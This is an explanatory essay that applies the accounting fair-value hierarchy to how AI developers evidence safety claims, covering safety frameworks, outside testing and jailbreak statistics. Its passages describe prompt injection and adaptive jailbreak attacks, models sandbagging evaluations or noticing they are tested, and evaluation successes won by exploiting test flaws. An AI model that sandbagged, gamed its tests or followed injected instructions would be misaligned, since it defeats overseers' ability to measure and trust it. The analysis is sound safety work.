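# Mark-to-model versus mark-to-market in how AI developers report safety readiness

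## Valuing assets without a market price, and what AI developers publish

A company can value an asset by marking it to market, which means recording it at the price outsiders pay for it, or by marking it to model, which means calculating a value using the company's own assumptions where there is no price. AI developers rely on a similar mix of evidence when they report how safe their models are. Some of their claims rest on internal estimates and on tests that the developer chose and ran, while outsiders have tried to disprove others. This reference applies the accounting terms to AI safety as its own analytical tool, and the usage is not established in either field.

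### The fair value hierarchy

The American accounting standard ASC 820 and its international counterpart, IFRS 13, use the same scheme to rank the evidence behind a value. Both concern "fair value", which the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement* defines as the price a company would receive for an asset in an orderly sale on the day of measurement. Fair value doesn't depend on the owner's plans. If other rules require a bank to report a bond at fair value, the bank must report what the bond would sell for today, even if it plans to keep it for ten years.

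The scheme sorts the inputs to a valuation into three levels. The American text, as Deloitte's *10.5 Fair Value Hierarchy* reproduces it, is nearly word for word the same as the international one:

- Level 1 inputs are quoted prices, without adjustment, for identical assets in an active market. Shares on a stock exchange are the usual case.
- Level 2 inputs are other observable data, such as the prices of similar assets, prices from markets with little trading, interest rates and credit spreads.
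- Level 3 inputs are unobservable. An example is an assumption about how many borrowers in an unusual pool of mortgages will default, when no market data bear on the question.

When FASB, the private board that writes the American standards, introduced the hierarchy in 2006, it classified data from sources independent of the company as observable and the company's own assumptions as unobservable. A company must use a Level 1 price if it has one, and may use Level 3 inputs only to the extent that observable inputs are unavailable.

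When a calculation mixes inputs from several levels, as many do, the whole value takes the level of the lowest-level input that significantly affects it. For example, a company that owns a security it is barred from selling for a year starts from a quoted price and deducts an amount for the restriction. If the deduction is large and the company had to estimate it without market data, the entire value is classified as Level 3.

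A price also doesn't rank higher because a third party supplied it. In January 2015 the committee that interprets the international standards considered such prices and concluded that their level depends on the inputs the third party used. The IFRS Foundation prints that conclusion alongside the standard.

### Why Level 3 values are legitimate, and easy to flatter

A company must report a value for an asset even if nobody is trading it. Level 3 covers this situation, and the company must still estimate the price a market participant would pay. Under the IFRS Foundation's text, it may begin with its own data but must adjust them if reasonably available information indicates that other market participants would use different figures, though it "need not undertake exhaustive efforts" to find out what they assume. It must also disclose its method and give quantitative information about the most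 important unobservable inputs. Auditors have their own procedures for testing such values.

The choice of assumptions can change an asset's estimated value considerably. Suppose a bank owns a claim to $100 due in five years, and nobody trades such claims. If the bank assumes that 10% of the money will never arrive and discounts the rest at 6% a year, the claim is worth 90 ÷ 1.06⁵, or about $67. If it assumes a 20% loss and discounts at 10%, the claim is worth 80 ÷ 1.10⁵, or about $50. In an uncertain year a reasonable person could defend either pair of assumptions, so the bank could honestly report the first value even though it is 35% higher than the second.

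*Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2009) reviewed three studies of how the stock market priced banks' assets in 2008. In all three, investors valued a reported dollar of Level 3 assets (priced with models) 20 to 30% below a reported dollar of Level 1 assets (priced from market quotes). The discount was smaller at banks with outside valuations, large audit firms, independent directors and strong internal controls. This does not prove that the banks overstated their assets, since investors may simply pay less for values they cannot check, or may have expected the banks to have to sell in a hurry. But the pattern suggests that outside checks made investors trust the reported values more.

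Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, is the best-known case of abuse. *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007) recounts that the US securities regulator told Enron in January 1992 that it would not object to mark-to-market accounting for natural gas trades. Enron then extended the method, apparently without asking again, to electricity, coal, paper pulp and its investments in young companies. By the end of 2000 the method covered about 35% of reported assets. The name was misleading because many of these assets had no quoted price, so management valued them itself. A former Enron software manager recalled: "When we marked to market, we were truly controlling our revenue." The court-appointed bankruptcy examiner concluded that Enron had overstated its 2000 profit by 96%, but mark-to-market accounting was only one of the practices responsible,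 and the examiner did not hire experts to revalue the assets. Gwilliam and Jackson also found that valuations from supposedly independent third parties had been unreliable.

### The Merrill Lynch sale of July 2008

Outsiders had to reconstruct what had gone wrong at Enron after it collapsed. At the investment bank Merrill Lynch, a single transaction made it possible to compare a model value with a price. The assets were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that pay out from a pool of other debts, in this case largely debts backed by American mortgages. They were "super senior", meaning first in line for payment. By mid-2008 house prices had fallen, borrowers were defaulting and trading in such securities had all but stopped.

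On 28 July 2008 Merrill Lynch agreed to sell a large block of them to an affiliate of Lone Star Funds, a private investment firm. The first three rows below come from Merrill Lynch's announcement (2008), and the last follows from the terms of the loan that came with the sale.

| | Billions of dollars | Cents per dollar of face value |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 30.6 | 100 |
| Value in Merrill's accounts, end of June | 11.1 | 36 |
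| Sale price | 6.7 | 22 |
| Buyer's own money | about 1.7 | about 5.5 |

Merrill had therefore already written the securities down by almost two thirds, and its valuation was still about 65% above the price the buyer agreed to pay. Some of that gap may reflect a further month of falling prices, but prices would have had to drop by 40% in that month to account for all of it. Merrill announced a further write-down of $4.4 billion. Its third-quarter report gives a realised loss of $4.9 billion, and the extra half billion is probably the loss of the same size that Merrill had announced on cancelling related hedges.

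Most, if not all, of these were Level 3 assets. At the end of June, Merrill Lynch counted $10.1 billion of securities of this class among its Level 3 trading assets, without separating out the ones it was about to sell. In Merrill Lynch's *Form 10-Q* (2008) for the third quarter, management attributed the fall in those assets mainly to the Lone Star deal. So the market price from a sale showed that a model value was too high.

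However, Merrill lent the buyer about 75% of the purchase price, or roughly $5 billion. If the loan went bad, Merrill could claim only the buyer's assets, which consisted entirely of the securities it had just bought. Leaving interest aside, if the securities eventually paid out $4 billion, the buyer would lose its $1.7 billion and Merrill would lose about $1 billion on the loan. If they paid out $9 billion, the buyer would repay the loan and keep the rest. The buyer, an affiliate of Lone Star, therefore had most of the upside, while Merrill still bore much of the risk of further losses. A buyer can afford to agree to a higher headline price on such terms.

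The blog post *Actual Merrill CDO Sale* (2008) put the real price at 5.47% of face value by counting only the buyer's cash. That is too low, because it treats the seller's loan as worthless, and a claim on $30.6 billion of mortgage securities was worth something. The price a buyer would have paid without the loan was presumably between 5.5 and 22 cents on the dollar. Narrowing that range requires a model to estimate the loan's value. Merrill included the loan in its own Level 3 trading assets, where it offset most of the decrease from the sale.

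### The objection from forced sales

Merrill was also under pressure to sell. The day after the sale, it announced a share offering to raise $8.5 billion, and its chief executive, John Thain, said the bank wanted to take advantage of the sale "on an accelerated basis". Seven weeks later it agreed to a takeover by Bank of America. Hurried sellers tend to get less than an asset is worth, so this pressure may have lowered the 22-cent price, although another factor may have raised it.

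Critics of valuing assets at market prices built a general argument on cases like this. In a panic, buyers disappear and prices can fall below any sensible estimate of what the assets will eventually pay. A bank that has to record those prices reports a loss, which reduces the capital that regulators require it to hold. For example, a bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital just meets a simple rule that capital must be at least 8% of assets. If it writes down its assets by $2, it has $6 of capital, which supports only $75 of assets. If it cannot raise new capital, it has to sell $23 worth of assets into the same bad market. Its sales push prices down further, other banks must then record the lower prices, and sound institutions can end up short of capital too.

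Laux and Leuz accepted that the mechanism is possible but doubted that it did much damage in 2008. The accounting rules exclude prices from forced liquidations and let banks use models when a market stops working, and banks used them widely. At American bank holding companies, the share of fair-value assets valued at quoted prices fell from 34% in early 2007 to 19% two years later. Most of the troublesome mortgage securities had never been Level 1. Loans typically made up half or more of these companies' assets, and most were not carried at fair value.

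They then looked for signs that banks had written assets down too far and instead found signs that banks had not written them down far enough. For the four largest bank holding companies, they compared the loan losses implied by each bank's disclosures with estimates from regulators and outside analysts. Even the lowest outside estimate was higher than the bank's figure, by 45% at Wells Fargo and 76% at Bank of America. Some of the outside estimates assumed a severe downturn, which weakens the comparison a little, but one made in January 2009, before regulators announced their stress tests, also suggested that the write-downs were too small.

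It is harder to tell whether the market prices were wrong. In April 2008 the Bank of England judged that an index of securities backed by home loans overstated losses by more than 20%. But in October 2009, after the worst of the crisis, the index was considerably lower, so the observers who had called the price irrational may have been wrong.

Laux and Leuz cautioned that market pricing may have done little harm because banks used so little of it, and they did not recommend extending it. A later summary, *What the financial crisis teaches us*, concludes from the evidence since the crisis that fair value accounting did not cause or worsen it, although the summary relies partly on Laux and Leuz's own papers. The objection is still a valid warning about individual prices, but it is a weak argument for trusting the owner's model instead, given the direction the banks' errors seem to have taken.

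### What AI developers publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have to quantify, or at least judge, how dangerous a model would be if they released it. That danger has no price, and the companies assess it in a small set of documents.

The basic document is the safety framework, a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if it finds them. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger protection. For instance, a developer might set a threshold at the point where a model could substantially help a person with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon.

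The protections are called safeguards. One common kind is a classifier, a second, usually smaller AI system that reads requests and answers, blocking any that are dangerous. Others guard against someone stealing the model and running it without the classifier.

When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, a report with test results and the reasons for going ahead. A card can run to hundreds of pages, and readers would look there to learn whether the developer thinks the model has reached a threshold. A risk report appears periodically and has a wider scope. In it, the developer states its overall level of risk, across models and safeguards together, and argues for that conclusion.

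Suppose a developer concludes in a system card that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons. Even if the test scores are accurate, the developer has to assume that its testers drew out the most the model can do, and that a written test about laboratory work indicates how much a real attacker would gain. If no outside data can confirm those assumptions, they serve as unobservable inputs, and the safety claim is marked to model. The claim is marked to market when an outside adversarial test or events in real use determine its value. In such a test, people who do not answer to the developer try to make the claim fail. A developer that changes a claim because new evidence contradicts it is re-marking it, up or down.

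AI safety has no counterpart to a stock exchange, where thousands of trades a day produce a price regardless of the owner's wishes. Outside tests happen one at a time, as the Lone Star sale did. The developer often supplies the access and technical information the testers need, and sometimes pays their fee.

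## Sorting safety claims by who tested them and how hard

Many safety assessments involve outsiders, but that alone doesn't mark a claim to market. Accountants likewise rank a third party's price by the inputs used to produce it. To sort a safety claim, it helps to ask who chose the test, who ran it, whether the tester gains from finding a failure, and who can suppress the result.

Safety tests are often only partly independent of the developer. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5, its experts designed and ran the attack, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests they tried to get the model to answer, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many requests. It hardly matters who wrote the requests,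 because the attack succeeded, but if it had failed, readers would have needed to know whether the safeguards would also have blocked requests that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes one reason for assessors to flatter OpenAI, but it also means they earn nothing extra for breaking a safeguard. OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so readers who see only the approved reports can't tell whether it has blocked an unfavourable finding.

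### Three grades of evidence

The answers sort the evidence for a claim into three grades:

- Internal estimate: the developer, or a contractor following its design, produces the evidence and draws the conclusion.
- Outside review: independent people read the developer's evidence and argument, without a new attempt to break the system.
- Outside adversarial test or real-world outcome: the only evidence that marks a claim to market.

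A safety claim usually draws on several kinds of evidence. It takes the grade of the weakest kind that significantly affects it, as an asset valued from mixed inputs does. If outsiders have attacked a classifier but only the developer has estimated how much harm an answer that gets past it could do, the claim that overall risk is low is still an internal estimate.

Others draw the line between review and testing in much the same place. Buck, of the safety research group Redwood Research, separates "evidence analysis", such as reviewing developers' risk reports, from "fact generation", such as attacking their classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, distinguishes "confirmation" of a developer's own work from "robustness" assessments, in which assessors use their own methods. Under the Forum's definition, robustness assessors can be the developer's employees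 if they are independent enough of the team that did the original work. In this report, those employees' results count as internal because the employees still answer to the developer.

Outside review of a safety claim resembles auditing a Level 3 value. Under PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the American standard for auditing accounting estimates, an auditor can use one or more of three approaches: test the process the company used, develop an independent estimate, or examine later events and transactions. Testing the process can expose bad data or an unreasonable assumption. An independent estimate provides a second opinion, but where no market data exist, it also comes from a model, and only a later transaction, such as Merrill Lynch's sale to Lone Star, provides an actual price.

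To estimate the worst a malicious user could do with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. It changed the process in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Their review probably improved the estimate, but the reviewers did not try to draw more dangerous abilities out of the model themselves.

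Reviewers can also adopt the developer's view of the problem. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. Reviewers of AI safety work mostly read documents, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that these describe the intended design, which may differ from the system in operation. Buck suspects that outsiders should generate only a small part of the facts that matter for risk and that companies should report the rest. If so, many overall risk claims will never rise above the second grade.

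### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 dangerous requests to a model and its safeguards block every one. If each request independently has the same chance p of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

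Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

An attacker can try repeatedly, and the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.003 and k = 1,000, that is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. This matches the confidence level because both calculations use the same equation. If a developer runs as many trials as the attacker will make and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is still high enough to give the attacker a 95% chance of success. To limit an attacker with 1,000 tries to a 5% chance, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.005%, and showing that at 95% confidence would take about 58,000 trials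 without a failure. The true rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero, but the clean test results can't show that.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still give out dangerous information, even in ordinary use, once it is answering billions of requests. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad output, then used how the largest of those probabilities grew with the number of queries to forecast failures in up to a thousand times as many queries.

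Real requests also differ in how likely an attack is to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under their model, the share of requests for which every try has failed after N tries falls roughly in proportion to 1/N^α, where α depends on the attack, the model and the scoring. If that share is half after 100 tries, it falls to about 20% after 1,000 tries when α is 0.4, but only to about 40% when α is 0.1. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also found an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that did worse than a rival on the first try but better by the fifteenth,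 so single-try success rates may not show which attack is stronger over many tries.

### Attackers who choose and adapt

Both of the simple formulas assume independent trials, but a determined attacker deliberately violates that assumption by choosing the requests, dropping what fails and building on what nearly worked. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material to hijack an AI agent that reads it. On 1,024 tasks, the researchers first tried a fixed attack and then let the attacker revise it, with up to 64 attempts per task. The third column below applies the repeated-attempt formula to the first-try rate, and the other figures are results for four of the seven models tested.

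| Model | Fixed attack, one try | 64 independent tries, by formula | Adaptive attack, up to 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |

The adaptive attacker succeeded more often than the formula predicted against six of the seven models. Sonnet 5 was the exception, probably because its weaknesses were concentrated in certain tasks and extra attempts on the others achieved little. Kimi K2 looked more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5 on the fixed attacks, but it was about three times as easy for an adaptive attacker to break. A developer's block rate on a fixed set of requests is therefore weaker evidence than the 3/n bound implies, and how much weaker can't be calculated from the formulas.

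Small changes in wording can alter the probability of a harmful answer, even without a clever attacker. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found this by comparing harmful queries with 25 rewrites that kept the meaning. The estimate for a single query was therefore a poor guide to the model's behaviour. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. They broke every model at least once, although only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Attackers can also reuse successful attacks, since those that had worked on the most robust models then worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. The contestants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers often can't.

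Attack figures can overstate the danger too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones, but the adaptive runs used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases. Lenient scoring can also inflate the figures. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the scorer only checked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter scorer and 42% in an informal manual review.

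### Assumptions a developer should declare

A test with enough trials and a skilled attacker can still measure the wrong thing. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for an existing model. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, designs proxy evaluations for them, and tries to get the model to pass. If the model fails, the developer infers that it is unlikely to be dangerous. That inference holds only if the list of threats is complete, any dangerous model would pass the proxies, and the testers drew out all of the model's relevant abilities. Claims about future models require further assumptions, such as that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one, early enough for a scheduled test to catch it.

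Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulation to make developers publish and justify these assumptions. Outside experts would judge the justifications, and development would stop where they were inadequate. Accounting rules already require similar disclosure for unobservable inputs at Level 3. The requirement to stop development is much more demanding. Since they also argue that many of the assumptions can't be well justified at present, a strict version would probably halt work on the most capable models now. A reader can accept the case for disclosure without accepting the halt.

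Their follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that tests set a lower limit on a model's ability but never an upper one, since a failure may only mean that the testers used poor tools. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

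How much testers must find depends on the risk. For misuse by people, they only have to draw out more of the model's abilities than attackers could. Barnett and Thiergart think that is possible in principle, especially if testers can use versions of the model without safety training and the developer can prevent its theft. For a model that acts against its developer's wishes, testers would have to find everything the model could do, and no known method can show that they have found it all.

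### Where the comparison with markets fails

Safety tests differ from market prices. A buyer who overpays for a share loses money, but nobody trades safety, and a tester who wrongly declares a model safe may lose nothing except reputation. A share also has one price at a time, whereas a safety result depends on which harm is being tested. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attackers succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 41% of tasks when they only wanted to influence its answer, and on 8% when they wanted it to change something in an application.

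Market prices can move either way on similar evidence, but a safety test tells us more when it finds a problem than when it doesn't. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. The same goes for holes in a safeguard. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious hole, and that a certain tester would find such a hole 40% of the time. A successful attack would raise the observer's estimate to 100%, but a failed one would lower it only to 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or about 38%. If the tester would find such a hole 90% of the time, a failed attack would lower the estimate to about 9%. A failed attack is therefore informative only if readers know how hard the tester tried and with what access.

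An outside test can also give the wrong answer, much as a hurried sale can give the wrong price. In another of the UK institute's cyber evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. A tester with less time or money would have understated the model's ability. Tests can also overstate ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first measured that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Both cases appear in OpenAI's playbook, and OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but one case shows a test understating ability and the other shows a test overstating it. Artificial conditions can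 also make results misleading, particularly if a model recognises that it is being tested.

Some harms are too severe to test by letting them happen. Nobody can release a pathogen to learn whether a model's instructions work. Barnett and Thiergart write that training a powerful misaligned model and using it inside the company could lead to a catastrophic loss of control before anyone tests the finished model. Ordinary testing can also create risks. OpenAI has disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation by the contractor Irregular could reach the public internet because someone had misconfigured a supposedly isolated environment. For the worst harms, outsiders can adversarially test parts of a claim, such as whether a classifier blocks a request, but the estimate of what a failure would lead to remains marked to model.

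## Which safety framework commitments rest on which kind of evidence

In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which evidence will count and who will sign off on the result, much as a bank does in its valuation policy. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Under their current frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each make the main judgments themselves, namely whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough.

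Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is Version 2 (2025). In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document on its legal duties but described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has not yet published a replacement.

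### Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold

Anthropic sets four thresholds:

- Non-novel chemical or biological weapons: the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
- Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
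- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on the model, and it has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research: the model could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large and excellent research teams. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Only the last comes with numbers. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into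 one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The new rate has to be double each of two baselines. The first is the fastest progress Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, which is a historical fact. The second is the rate Anthropic would expect today without that help, which is an unobservable input once researchers use AI all day.

Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet seen. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

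Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold in July 2026, after a question came up in internal discussion. It decided that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is much faster than it would have been without AI. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to that rate, AI would have doubled the speed of research without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend is not a sign of that. The distinction is sensible, but an outsider who showed that AI had doubled the speed of research would no longer have shown that Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

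OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level opens a new kind of route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology, for example, a model reaches the High level if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline at 2021 keeps it from rising as AI improves, but OpenAI doesn't say how much help is meaningful.

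OpenAI's self-improvement category has the most measurable definition in either framework. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes generational improvements in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example, and says a step of that size would have to take about four weeks. Even with this definition, OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, and outsiders don't necessarily know when it finished a model.

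OpenAI also plans for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It suggests either finding a way to elicit the model's full ability or assuming a conservative upper limit on it. Assuming an upper limit would make an uncertain estimate more cautious, but the limit is still OpenAI's own figure.

### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

Anthropic commits itself only to its own plans, which are less demanding than its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, at the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to make a strong case that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to reliably get past the safeguards or cause catastrophe with a stolen model. This would probably require security at about the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan at that threshold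 is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to share information about the most worrying threats with policymakers.

Anthropic's existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, date from May 2025. They include classifiers, security controls, and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first generation of "Constitutional Classifiers". Someone could check this by attacking the old and new classifiers with the same methods, but Anthropic doesn't name a test or a tester. It also expects to satisfy its recommendation for non-novel weapons, but won't guarantee this because attackers adapt.

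Anthropic did measure one of its published goals against outsiders' results. It planned to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic made the comparison itself and judged whose findings were more substantial. Even if a developer finds more jailbreaks than its bounty participants, many may remain undiscovered.

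OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development. It doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently", so an outsider can't test this commitment the way they could test a rule that an attacker with 1,000 tries should succeed at most 5% of the time. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also preferred the new version's structure to the old one's and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company.

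At both companies, insiders make the final decision. Anthropic's staff draft the risk report. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do next. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway.

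OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### When outsiders must take part

Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic's officers, board or Trust decide whether the public version leaves out that much.

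This makes the rule somewhat circular. An outsider who thinks Anthropic is wrong about the threshold can't use the rule to get a review, because the rule depends on Anthropic's own conclusion. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to request a review of any risk report, in public or in private, and it must also approve the reviewers.

When Anthropic owes an outside review, the terms are fairly strict, though the review isn't an adversarial test. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to hire it. Reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and have about 30 days to comment. They can criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They also assess whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

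About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewer checks, for example, whether Anthropic published a report on time and sent it to the right people, but not whether the report's conclusions were right.

Employees provide another check. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can complain if they think the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, it had to share the full version with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive. These employees may know more than any outside reviewer, but they work for the company whose report they are checking.

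OpenAI's commitments to involve outsiders are looser. It takes feedback from academics, independent experts and others "where appropriate" when deciding which dangerous capabilities to track. It has outsiders stress-test its safeguards only if it judges that a deployment warrants this and if good testing is available.

Both companies involve outsiders more often than their frameworks require. When Anthropic (2026) introduced its review rule in February, it said that none of its models required a review yet but that it was already running pilots. Its most far-reaching promise of access is also outside its framework. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has voluntarily committed to working with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, and has begun to do so. He wants legislation to require such evaluators,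 along with testing and auditing.

### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy required Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

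Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. The old promise had applied regardless of what other developers did, and Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound that way.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little traction with the US federal government.

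Some protections might be out of reach for any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models against theft by the most capable state attackers. The report called the highest level of security "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had stopped.

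The ambiguity of the thresholds is a weak reason for dropping a commitment to pause. It is a good reason to look for better evidence or let someone else make the judgment, but it doesn't explain why a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous should be free to continue. The collective action argument is stronger because it would apply even if the thresholds were clear. But it depends on what rivals would do, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It withdrew the commitment because of a forecast, before the commitment had forced it to stop.

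Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but argued that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. That seems right, and when a promise is changed openly, readers can at least see the change and argue about it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's fundamental principle is flexibility. A commitment to pause matters most when the company has a lot to lose by pausing. If the company can withdraw the commitment as that moment approaches, outsiders should give it little weight from the start.

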